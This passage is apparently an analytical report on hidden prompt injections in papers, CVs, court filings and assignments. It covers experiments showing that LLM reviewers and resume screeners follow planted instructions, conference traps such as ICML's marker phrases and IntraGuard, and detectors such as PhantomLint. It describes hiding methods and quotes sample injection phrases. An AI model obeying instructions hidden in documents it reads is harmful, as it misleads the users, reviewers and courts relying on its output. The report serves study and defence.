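The same searches on four other preprint servers, which cover psychology, biology, medicine and the social sciences, found nothing. Lin also found no cases in published papers, but treats 18 as a minimum. Authors could hide an instruction in the copy they submit for review and delete it before posting the paper publicly, and outsiders usually can't search a conference's submission system.

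Seven of the papers contained the same two sentences. Lin takes this as a sign that researchers copied the trick from one another rather than each devising their own. That seems plausible, although a search for set phrases finds repeated wording more easily than original wording.

### The defence that reviewers were lazy

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many journals and conferences forbid reviewers from giving submissions to a language model, partly because this can breach confidentiality. By this argument, the hidden text could mislead only reviewers who were already breaking the rules.

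Researchers who hid instructions in their papers had some grounds for suspecting that reviewers were giving the papers to language models. Lin cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. But some reviewers may have used AI only to polish their own prose, without uploading the paper.

Lin replies that a genuine trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author, for example by telling the model to review a different paper. All the instructions Lin found favoured the author. The reply is strong because an enthusiastic review does not prove that a model wrote it, and to expose the reviewer, the author would also have to challenge a review that was helping the paper. The next section covers genuine traps, including those that conference organisers plant.

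Lin became more cautious about how serious the offence was. In the first version of the article, posted on 8 July 2025, Lin called the practice a novel form of research misconduct and took the wording as evidence of intent to manipulate. In the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, Lin calls it a "questionable research practice", a lesser category that does not require proof of intent. American research agencies reserve the term misconduct for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Lin adds that an institution might still judge a case more severely if someone proved that the deception had affected an editorial decision.

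### How publishers and conferences responded

Search Engine Journal reports that one paper was replaced on arXiv with a new version, with only a note that improper content had been corrected. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, explicitly banned manipulative hidden prompts for 2026.

Rules on reviewers' use of AI still vary. When Lin checked in July 2025, the publisher Elsevier prohibited it, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Of 100 leading medical journals, 46 banned AI in peer review, 32 allowed it under conditions, and 22 gave no guidance.

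Starting with its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gives every submission an AI-written review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews contain no scores, and people still decide which papers to accept. An author who hides instructions in a paper for this conference can't claim to be catching reviewers who break the rules, because the organisers send every paper to a model.

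### Whether hidden prompts change AI reviews

Experiments have produced results ranging from no measurable effect to almost complete control of the score.

*Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) first tested one of the real arXiv prompts. The researchers added it in white text to two papers that ICLR had rejected, then asked GPT-4o to review each paper five times with the prompt and five times without. With the prompt, one paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and the other's stayed at 8. GPT-4o also kept listing weaknesses, despite the prompt's instruction not to.

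The researchers then wrote their own hidden prompts and tested them on 26 rejected ICLR papers. They based the review requests on a survey of scholars, so that the requests would resemble what a hurried reviewer might type. The hidden prompts generally worked on GPT-4o and o3, both OpenAI models. They also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, though success there depended heavily on adapting the text to the model. In direct comparisons, the prompts from the arXiv papers had no effect or worked less well.

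In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues used a larger sample of 400 papers from two conferences, half accepted and half rejected. They placed several sentences of white text on every page and compared the scores three models gave before and after.

| Model | ICLR papers, average score out of 10 | NeurIPS papers, average score out of 10 |
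|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.54 → 5.86 | 5.51 → 5.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.37 → 4.82 | 4.72 → 5.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.48 → 4.49 | 4.89 → 4.79 |

The first two models gave slightly higher scores, while the changes for Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough to be due to chance. The hidden text could also lower a score. GPT-4o mini gave one paper a score of 1 because it detected the text.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found much larger effects. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed every paper three times: once unaltered, once with two sentences praising the paper and asking for high scores, and once with two sentences doing the opposite. The table gives the share of ratings at "borderline accept" or above for six of the models. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43 per cent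 of the time.

| Model | No added text | Favourable text | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 barely reacted to the added text, but more than half of their ratings were numbers that were not on the review form, such as 4. They were not following the reviewer's instructions either, so their results are poor evidence that they could resist manipulation.

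### Why the results differ so much

Part of the explanation is that the models already scored papers highly. GPT-4o gave rejected papers 8 out of 10 or more, which left little room for a hidden prompt to raise the score. This limit does not apply to the hostile text in Keuper's experiment. Favourable text raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's result only from 94% to 100%, but hostile text lowered it to 0%.

The experiments also delivered the instructions differently. Keuper inserted the text directly into the model's input, just before the paper, so the model always received it in a prominent place. Bonifazi and colleagues hid theirs in PDFs, and the ingestion pipeline might have removed it. We therefore can't tell from their results whether Gemini 2.0 Flash ignored the instruction or never received it.

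Keuper tested this step separately by placing white text and tiny text above a paper's title. ChatGPT's website and the extraction library PyMuPDF kept both kinds. Gemini's website dropped both, as it did with hidden text in Liu and Ming's short files. Mistral's OCR service kept the text when given the PDF but lost it when given images of the pages. Whether hidden instructions manipulate a paper's review could therefore depend on which assistant the reviewer uses.

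A modest change in scores can also look dramatic when an experiment counts only papers above a threshold. On ICLR's scale, 5 means "borderline reject" and 6 means "borderline accept". If a hidden prompt moved every paper from 5 to 6, the average score would rise by one point, but Keuper's acceptance rate would rise from 0 to 100 per cent. Conferences do use thresholds, at least informally, so both measures are useful.

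A reviewer's own request can outweigh the author's hidden one. When Bonifazi and colleagues asked for a rejection and a low score, the average scores from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell by about 1.4 to 1.7 points, several times the effect of the hidden text. When they combined this request with the hidden text, only GPT-4o mini's scores recovered significantly. Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when the reviewer asked for critical comments.

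Newer models have since replaced all those tested in these three experiments, so the exact figures describe systems from 2025 and earlier. But in a study published in July 2026, Federico Torrielli and colleagues ran 100 papers through ChatGPT and Gemini, and Search Engine Journal reports that instructions to be positive succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time.

There is also reason to doubt AI reviews that haven't been manipulated. Bonifazi and colleagues made 24 comparisons between the scores that models gave to accepted and rejected papers, without hidden text. The difference was not statistically significant in 15 of them, while human scores separated the two groups every time.

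### Hidden text in job applications

In July 2026 Ya'el Courtney, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, found instructions in white 2.25-point type in several CVs submitted for a laboratory technician's job. The instructions told AI systems to advance the candidate, and some also told the systems not to reveal the instruction, according to Search Engine Journal.

The best evidence on how often applicants do this comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier of 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ. The researchers used a program to find text that would be invisible or nearly so on the page, and a language model to judge whether the applicant had hidden it deliberately. They flagged 2,030 CVs, or 1.19 per cent of a recent collection and 0.91 per cent of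 one going back to 2019.

Zhang and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, but they also estimate from manual checks that 14 per cent of the flagged CVs were false alarms, such as decorative text or fragments of watermarks. A second program, which compared images of the pages with the extracted text, found 41 real cases that the first had missed. Correcting for both errors gives a rate of about 1.2 per cent among the recent CVs that both programs could process. The researchers also found no hidden text in 100 CVs that neither program had flagged, but a sample of that size could easily miss a problem affecting 2 per cent of such CVs, so the true total could be considerably higher.

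Hiding text in CVs is older than AI screening. From late 2019 to late 2023, between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent of the CVs in the longer collection contained hidden text. The share rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, perhaps because of publicity about prompt injection, then fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. That is back within its earlier range, although the paper's summary describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. The number of CVs with hidden text submitted through hireEZ's matching product still grew, because the total number of applications grew.

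The hidden text was mostly lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Explicit instructions made up 9.5 per cent of the cases in the recent collection and 4.3 per cent in the longer one. That is roughly 140 CVs, or one in 1,400. Some instructions were as crude as "Hire Me". None used the strings of apparent nonsense that researchers generate by computer to attack particular models.

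Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords are popular because they work with more kinds of software. Many hiring systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills and education, then match those fields against the job. An instruction may be lost during sorting, but a false claim of ten years' programming experience goes into the right field. A later paper, *ResumeShield* (2026), says the CV study reported that false qualifications work more reliably than instructions, but Zhang and colleagues only hypothesised this, since they had no data on who got interviews or jobs.

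### Whether hidden text changes the ranking

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two models to rank ten invented CVs for a job in IT support. In one set of tests, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In the other, five had five years and five had ten. The researchers then added a sentence to one CV, either praising the candidate or ordering the model to rank the candidate first, and repeated each test 100 times. The table shows how many places the candidate rose on average.

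| Candidate | Added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the other nine | Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Equal to the other nine | Order | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| One of the five weaker candidates | Praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| One of the five weaker candidates | Order | 6.5 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that a weaker candidate can occasionally overtake a stronger one, but "occasionally" seems to understate the effect for DeepSeek. If the model normally put the five stronger candidates first, the weaker ones would average eighth place, and a rise of 6.5 places would take one of them to first or second.

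The advantage shrank as more candidates used the same sentence, since only one candidate can come first. With DeepSeek, the advantage had almost vanished once about 80 per cent of the CVs contained the sentence. Only about one real CV in 1,400 contains such an instruction, so the few applicants who use them could gain the most.

The results do not show that any real applicant gained, though. The experiment covered one job and two older models, and the researchers gave the models the added sentence directly, not as hidden text in a file. They also didn't test invented skills, which are much more common in real CVs and which a model trained to resist commands could still treat as true.

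### The Connecticut court filing

In October 2025 Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court over alleged privacy violations, discrimination and other matters. A clerk denied Elliott's request for a default, which is a ruling against a party that has failed to take a required step in a case. On 24 July 2026 Elliott filed another motion for default, which contained hidden text in three-point white type. The text told any AI model reading the document to agree with it and to help reverse the clerk's decision. A second filing that day contained part of the same text.

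The instruction could not have affected the ruling, because the Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings. Odd stretches of blank space in the two documents led to the discovery of the hidden text. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) credits Judge Walter Spader, who was reading the case on paper, with the discovery, while 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits someone working for the court.

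On 31 July the court ordered Elliott to explain the hidden text and warned against hiding any more. Elliott's next filing contained a hidden joke. On the morning of the hearing, 4 August, Elliott hid a greeting in one document and a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants video in another. At the hearing, Elliott said the original text was an audit to find out whether the court was using AI and the later messages were jokes, but Spader did not find this credible.

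Elliott later told 404 Media that the instruction could have had only two outcomes. Either the court used no AI and nobody would ever have found the text, or an AI system read it and the audit succeeded. This leaves out the outcome that worried the judge, in which a system follows the instruction and nobody notices. An audit would need the system's output to show that AI was used, perhaps by including a code word, but Elliott instructed the system to agree. Lin's objection to the researchers' defence therefore applies here too.

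404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the matter, and it ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed one and ignored it. A model's account of its own earlier reasoning is not very reliable, and this was one informal test, but it suggests that this wording would not have won the case, at least with ChatGPT.

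### Why the court punished a failed attempt

Spader's decision of 6 August focuses on the attempt rather than its effect. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the reasoning at length. A court filing is a message to the judge and the opposing party, and both must be able to trust that they are reading everything the author wrote. Spader compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other's knowledge, so the other side cannot respond. Elliott could have addressed AI systems openly in visible text, and Spader treated the decision to hide the text as evidence of a malicious purpose.

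Connecticut already had a rule requiring people who use AI for their filings to check its output. The rule's drafters were thinking of invented cases and quotations, not of litigants who tamper with what someone else's AI reads, so the judge relied on the court's general authority over its proceedings and the long-standing duty to be honest with the court.

Spader found no American decision on the question but cited one from Brazil, using Google's Gemini to translate it. In May 2026 a labour court there punished lawyers for hiding white text meant to manipulate the court's own AI system, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. The Connecticut court had no such system, but Spader considered the difference unimportant because Elliott's text was aimed at any reader's software. That could include software used by the defendant's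 lawyers, who might have relied on a summary of the motion to decide how to respond.

Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) notes that the risk to judges is also growing as more courts adopt AI tools that summarise filings. A year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned that hidden text could bias such a summary or affect how a court sorts its cases.

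Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now bring paper copies to the clerk's office. The lawsuit continues, and Elliott may still use AI to prepare filings but must check its output. Spader called the restriction the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the misuse. Elliott objected that light-grey text on paper could survive the court's scanning. That is possible, but the white text in the July motion would not survive, because a printer leaves white letters blank.

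## Hidden instructions used to detect or deter AI readers

A genuine trap for AI readers is an instruction to write something that doesn't help the trap's author and that a person would be very unlikely to write. Elliott's request for agreement and the requests for praise in the arXiv papers don't fit this description.

### How a trap works

Suppose a conference wants to know whether reviewers are giving papers to a chatbot.

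1. The organisers choose an unusual phrase and hide an instruction in the PDF that tells any language model to include the phrase in its review.
2. A reviewer who reads the page doesn't see the instruction and writes a review without the phrase.
3. Another reviewer uploads the PDF to a chatbot. The hidden instruction reaches the model with the rest of the text, and the model includes the phrase.
4. If this reviewer submits the result unchanged, the organisers find the phrase with a simple text search.

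The ingestion pipeline may drop the hidden text, the model may ignore it, or the reviewer may delete the phrase. A review without the phrase is therefore not evidence that a person wrote it.

The sign can be something other than a phrase. Philosophy News' *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) mentions a made-up citation, which a careless reviewer would be unlikely to check. The sign could also be invisible characters that the model adds to its answer. If the reader is an agent that can browse, the hidden text can include an instruction to open a web address that appears nowhere else. The server's log then records the visit, even if the agent's user never submits anything.

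Some hidden instructions instead tell the model to refuse the task. They are meant to deter people from using AI without anyone having to accuse them afterwards.

### How often models respond

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, tested hidden instructions that serve authors and ones that serve organisers, in 5,600 trials on 100 machine-learning papers published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the instructions in 78 per cent of cases and Gemini in 86 per cent. Instructions near the start of a paper worked better. These rates are averages over several kinds of instruction, and requests for a positive review nearly always worked, so some other kinds must have worked less often than the average.

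*IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a conference or journal add hidden instructions to papers before sending them to reviewers. The instructions can tell a chatbot to refuse to review the paper or ask it to include two marker phrases in the review. The software has three ways of hiding the text. One gives a page header false ActualText, another scatters tiny blank characters, each with its own ActualText, and the third places invisible text beneath lines of the paper. The wording of the instructions varies, partly because chatbots may filter out repeated text.

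The researchers uploaded 120 papers from 12 journals and conferences to chatbot websites between January and March 2026. Invisible text beneath the lines worked best.

| Chatbot and model | Refused or gave a warning | Included both markers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen Chat, Qwen3.5-Plus | 91% | 100% |
| Kimi, K2.5 | 97% | 92% |
| Doubao, Seed 2.0 | 85% | 82% |
| SuperGrok, Grok 4.1 | 62% | 78% |
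| ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 | 60% | 100% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 | 40% | 42% |
| Average | 76% | 84% |

The false headers had an average success rate of 50 per cent for refusals and 54 per cent for markers, while the tiny characters averaged 31 and 49 per cent. Markers probably did better because a model can add a phrase and still write the review its user asked for.

Combining all three methods made the trap harder to remove but sometimes less effective. GPT-5.1's refusal rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. This may be because a paper full of hidden commands looks more like an attack, though Ma and colleagues did not test this.

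IntraGuard's hidden instructions can't affect a chatbot that reads pages only as images, which is how Ma and colleagues say Gemini works. Instructions printed visibly in the footer worked every time on three Gemini models, but any reviewer could see and delete them. In a smaller test with 12 papers on Doubao, the markers rarely survived when the chatbot reworded its review, although most refusals still held. Neither kind of instruction worked when the request for a review developed gradually over several messages.

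### What happened at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) put hidden instructions in every paper submitted for its 2026 meeting. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that reviewers worked under one of two rules, one banning language models completely and the other allowing reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either rule was acceptable.

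The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and randomly chose two for each paper. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models included the phrases more than 80 per cent of the time. The organisers acted only on reviews written under the ban, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had merely reported the hidden text.

They found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, written by 506 people. ICML deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had the phrases in more than half of their reviews.

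The heaviest penalty was having a paper rejected. For each submission, ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified person, known as a reciprocal reviewer, to review other people's work. Of the 506 people, 398 had this role for a current submission. ICML rejected the 497 papers they had been nominated for, about 2 per cent of all submissions, even where co-authors had followed the rules.

Agarwal and colleagues say that the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, who copy a chatbot's answer without changing it. The trap was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The true rate of AI use was therefore probably higher than 1 per cent, but nobody can calculate it from these results. Ma and colleagues cite an estimate by Pangram, which analyses text for signs of AI writing, that models wrote 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026. That figure comes from a different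 conference and method, so the gap between 1 and 21 per cent doesn't measure how many reviewers the trap missed.

### The chance of accusing an honest reviewer

The probability of choosing any particular pair of phrases from ICML's list is less than one in ten billion. The chance of a false accusation is higher, because one review may contain several phrases from the list and a conference receives many reviews. If an honest review contains k of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that it contains both of the phrases chosen for its paper is about

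(k / 170,000)²

The chance of an accidental match is about 1.2 in a billion for a review that contains six of the phrases. ICML received roughly 80,000 reviews, since 795 were about 1 per cent of the total. If each contained six of the phrases, the chance of at least one accidental match among them would be about one in 10,000. ICML published the same figure for the reviews written under its ban, though its calculation may have used different assumptions. Even if every review contained 60 of the phrases, the chance of at least one accidental match among them all would be only about one in 100.

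Choosing the phrases at random protects honest reviewers, because any expressions a reviewer favours have no connection with the phrases chosen for a particular paper.

Fixed, common phrases are much riskier. The main markers in IntraGuard's tests were "In summary" and "Specifically", which occurred together in 0.05 per cent of 90,034 reviews from ICLR 2026, or about 45 reviews. At that rate, a conference with 80,000 reviews would have about 40 accidental matches. If chatbots wrote 1 per cent of its reviews and 84 per cent of those contained the markers, it would also have about 670 correct matches, so roughly one accusation in 18 would be false. With longer markers, the rate in the ICLR reviews rounded to 0.00 per cent, which could still mean as many as four reviews.

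NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes two of the phrases they requested, "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing. If it also requested the same phrases each time, ICML's calculation would not apply, and the risk of a false positive would depend on how often people naturally write phrases such as "the claims of the paper". The organisers declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the traps less effective, so outsiders can't estimate the error rate.

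These calculations cover only matches that occur by coincidence. A match also doesn't show whether a reviewer let a chatbot write everything or wrote a careful review and then gave it to a chatbot, along with the PDF, to correct the English. Both uses broke ICML's ban, and the penalties did not reflect the difference. Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference also records the names of people who violate its ethical standards and may give them to other conferences and journals, so a mistaken finding could affect someone's career beyond one meeting.

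### The Madagascar assignment

In July 2026 Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, posted a video about a similar trap in a midterm assignment. Students had to compare the technology of the Industrial Revolution with that of today. The instructions also included a request, in white text, to mention Madagascar nonsensically. Gibson reported that 32 of 35 students in two classes did so, and he failed them on that part of the exam. According to IBTimes UK's *Professor Goes Viral After Hidden AI Trap Exposes 32 ChatGPT Cheaters*, Gibson had expected ten or fewer, and one answer included the words "Madagascar wore a toaster to a basketball game".

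A person was very unlikely to write that sentence by accident. A more likely source of error was an honest student who could see the instruction. Reviewers have no reason to obey a command inside someone else's paper, but students are supposed to follow the instructions in an assignment, so a student who finds the hidden line and takes it seriously will write exactly what the teacher is looking for.

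At least one student seems to have seen the hidden line and followed it herself. Fisher (2026), in *University professor catches 31 out of 35 students using AI on midterm*, reports that two of the 32 students contested their grades. One succeeded after explaining that she had seen the line in dark mode, which displays pages on a dark background, and thought it was part of the exam. In The Daily Dot's *Professor Says Hidden Word in Test Caught Students Using AI*, a commenter says that as a student they used to paste the question into the document they were writing in, and would have found the line there and followed it.

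The result doesn't prove that 32 students used AI, and Gibson accepted that one of them had another explanation. Most of the others probably did use it, since only one other student appealed and the answers were so strange. But some students may accept a bad grade because they expect an appeal to fail. The word also doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote the whole answer or only a draft. The other three students may have used a chatbot too and proofread what it gave them. The figures come from Gibson's own videos, and The Daily Dot could not verify them independently.

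The Daily Wire's *Professor’s genius AI trap leaves 32 out of 35 students flunking midterm* reports that Gibson allows students to use AI if they ask, and that none of the 32 had asked. Oswalt and Williams report in *Professor uses hidden word to detect AI use on midterm exam* that Gibson does not intend to use the method again.

Mein-MMO's *Students secretly rely on AI, but a professor has had enough* describes an earlier case in which Will Teague, a history lecturer in San Angelo, Texas, hid a passage meant only for AI in an assignment. The trap flagged 33 of 122 papers. When Teague offered the class a chance to confess, another 14 students admitted using AI, so the trap had missed at least 14 of 47 users, or 30 per cent.

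### People the trap was not meant for

A blind student using a screen reader could hear the Madagascar line as an ordinary part of the assignment and have to guess whether it was a mistake, a joke or a requirement. A blind reviewer could hear a warning from the committee not to review or summarise the paper, perhaps on every page. Whether this happens depends on how the author hid the text and on the software, so organisers need to test it.

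Ma and colleagues checked that people could still scroll, search, highlight, annotate and follow links in the altered papers, but their list doesn't include a screen reader. In 11 of 720 attempts to copy a passage, the copied text contained scrambled characters from the hidden instruction, which was placed invisibly beneath the lines. Adding fewer instructions reduced the problem without making the markers noticeably less effective.

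Hidden prompts can also harm the authors whose papers contain them. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover sometimes converts papers to Word for reviewing, which made some of the NeurIPS prompts visible. He assumed that the first paper's authors had planted them and initially rejected it, then withdrew the objection after finding prompts in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who reported the prompts not to penalise the papers. A reviewer who rejected a paper because of a prompt but didn't report it would not have received that message.

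The reviewers in ICML's case had agreed to the ban, which is stronger consent than most students give. Authors are in a different position because the organisers alter a document that carries the authors' names. Atito found the prompt in the version of her paper that NeurIPS had prepared for reviewers. Ma and colleagues compare the practice to plagiarism checks, which conferences run without asking each author, but those checks add nothing to the paper. They recommend that conferences state in their rules for authors and reviewers that they use traps.

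Disclosing the use of hidden prompts seems to weaken detection less than organisers might fear. ICML still found 795 reviews although its method was public, and a general notice doesn't have to reveal the phrases. A notice would also help someone like Auer work out who had planted a prompt, and it might discourage reviewers from using a chatbot.

Auer objects more broadly that traps treat reviewers as suspects and damage the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of careless AI reviews. Both may be right, since authors can support a measure that offends conscientious reviewers. For 2026, ICLR instead allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. This policy avoids the problems of hidden text, but ICLR needs another way to identify reviewers who don't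 disclose their use.

### How a trap differs from an attack

Traps and attacks are the same kind of input to a model, an indirect prompt injection, so training models to resist such instructions will also weaken traps. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower rates on GPT-5.2, which flagged their instructions as malicious, to this resistance. A model's reply may also mention the hidden text to the user, which warns the person the trap was meant to catch.

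Ma and colleagues argue that developers should not try to eliminate every hidden instruction, because some have good uses. Keeping only the useful ones would be difficult, because a model can't distinguish a real "committee warning" from an attacker's copy by the text alone. Protecting people's email and files matters more than preserving a way to catch careless reviewers, so conferences should expect these traps to become less reliable.

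A hidden instruction to include a marker in a review doesn't change the model's assessment of the paper the way an instruction to praise it does. The organisers also have no stake in whether a particular paper is accepted. An author who set a similar trap could report only the reviewers who recommended rejection, even if all of them had used a chatbot. ICML accepts hidden prompts intended only to detect AI reviewers, according to Philosophy News, but traps are fairer when the organisers run them and apply the results to everyone.

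Refusals are closer to an attack because they stop the model from doing what its user asked. At ICML, they would have obstructed reviewers who were allowed to use a model to understand the papers. Markers could also add odd phrases to those reviewers' notes, but the organisers took no action over them.

One author who had hidden a request for a good review compared it to putting hot sauce in one's lunch to catch a co-worker who steals it, since neither has any effect unless someone breaks the rules. ICML replied that offering a reviewer a bribe is wrong even though reviewers aren't supposed to accept bribes. The comparison fits a marker better, because a marker gives its author no advantage. But it assumes that only rule-breakers will be affected, and Gibson's student in dark mode was following the instructions on her screen.

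## Finding hidden content and limiting the harm it does

Honest documents often contain text that readers don't see, so a defence needs a rule for telling harmful differences between the visible and extracted text from harmless ones. Under Liu and Ming's definition of consistency, the extracted text must not add, contradict or omit any claim that would change the result of the user's task. When the clerk asks for the amount due on the invoice, a hidden description of the company's logo passes this test, but a hidden total of €12,000 fails it. The test also works on a model's answers, so someone outside a service can apply it without seeing the extracted text.

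Software can't apply the definition directly, because that would require knowing what the user will ask and what a person would understand from the page. Existing tools instead look for signs that are easier to check, such as words in the file that don't appear in a picture of the page, unusual file structures, or wording that resembles known attacks.

### Comparing extracted text with the page

*PhantomLint* describes a program by Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne that searches PDFs and web pages for hidden prompts. It works as follows:

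1. Divide the document into short blocks of text and record where each block lies on the page.
2. Search each block for passages similar in meaning to ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review".
3. If a block contains such a passage, draw the small part of the page that the block occupies and run OCR on the picture.
4. List the words in the block that OCR did not find.
5. Report a hidden prompt if the missing words overlap the suspicious passage.

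OCR is slow, so the program uses it only on suspicious blocks. It draws only a small region because a visible copy of the same words elsewhere on the page could make the hidden copy seem visible. The method does not depend on how an author hid the text, because white letters, covered letters and a font with blank glyphs all produce a picture without the words.

OCR software can sometimes read text that people can't see. The OCR program that Murray used could read almost-white letters on a white background, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before reading them.

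Murray tested the program on 3,402 documents.

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test files with a hidden prompt | 26 | Found all 26 |
| Real documents with a hidden prompt | 113 | Found all 113 |
| Real documents with a visible prompt | 6 | No alarms |
| Papers accepted by ICML in 2025 | 3,257 | 3 false alarms |

The three false alarms give a false positive rate of about 0.092 per cent. All three came from OCR errors, two involving non-English letters and one involving very small print. With so few alarms, the true rate for such papers could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.27 per cent.

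The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence because Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for phrases that people use in hidden prompts. Several of those phrases closely match the program's own list. A hidden prompt with original wording would have been harder for Murray to find and for the program to recognise.

PhantomLint also misses hidden claims. A block that contains only a false total or a list of invented skills does not resemble the ten phrases, so the program never compares it with the page. More than 90 per cent of the hidden injections that Zhang and colleagues found in CVs were of this kind. The program could run OCR on every block instead, but it would take longer and raise many more false alarms because of OCR errors.

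Zhang and colleagues used two detectors to look for hidden claims in CVs. The first flags letters smaller than 4 points, colours close to the background and areas with almost no ink, then has a language model judge the flagged words. The second has a model compare images of all the pages with the extracted text.

| | Rules, then a language model | Page images against text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per CV | 1.35 seconds | 24.8 seconds |
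| Average cost per CV | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Alarms that were correct | 86.1% | 92.7% |

At these rates, checking all 196,682 CVs costs about $20 with the rules and more than $2,600 with the page images. The image method also timed out on some long CVs, and its model sometimes reported plainly visible text as hidden.

The two detectors make different mistakes, so an alarm from both is much stronger evidence than an alarm from one. The researchers checked 100 of the CVs that both detectors flagged, and all 100 contained deliberately hidden text. The share of real cases was 60 per cent among CVs flagged only by the rules and 48 per cent among those flagged only by the detector that uses page images.

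Detectors that read only the extracted text did badly. Zhang and colleagues gave three of them 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged nearly all the CVs without hidden text, so fewer than one in 100 of its alarms was correct, about the same as flagging CVs at random. The test favoured the researchers' own two detectors, because it used only hidden text that both had already found. But a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills, so the words alone give a detector little evidence that the list was hidden.

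### Scanning a file's structure

Drawing every page is slow, so Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that inspects a PDF's internal structure instead. It looks for features that can make the extracted text differ from the page, such as replacement text, unpainted letters, switched-off layers and fonts with missing Unicode information. It took less than 0.3 seconds per file, while drawing the pages and running OCR on them took more than 20 seconds on the same computer.

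The scanner flagged all 25 extraction gaps, but Liu and Ming had written its rules with those gaps in mind. Of seven files from someone else's attack toolkit, it flagged five and missed the two that hid text in metadata and zero-width characters. Liu and Ming also measured how often it flags ordinary files.

| Type of warning | 5,000 PDFs from the web | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden meaning | 0.46% | 0.02% |
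| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The font warnings behind the 6.81 per cent come mainly from TeX, which often embeds fonts without a ToUnicode map. Liu and Ming checked 30 of these warnings by hand and found nothing suspicious. A conference that rejected every paper with a font warning would therefore turn away hundreds of honest authors.

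Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a closer look. Even if no academic paper triggered more than one type of warning, only about 10 per cent of them would need the slow comparison. This would cut the average time per paper from 20 seconds to about 2.3. But a file that hides text in a new way that no rule covers would never reach the comparison.

Scanning for structure works less well with Office files, because many of the relevant features are routine there. Liu and colleagues looked for 21 such features in 4,263 ordinary files and found at least one in 17.5 per cent of them. Sixteen of the features were rare enough to be useful warnings, but the other five, including hidden columns and alternative text for images, were too common. The researchers suggest that extractors record where each piece of text came from, so that later software can treat an image description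 differently from a paragraph.

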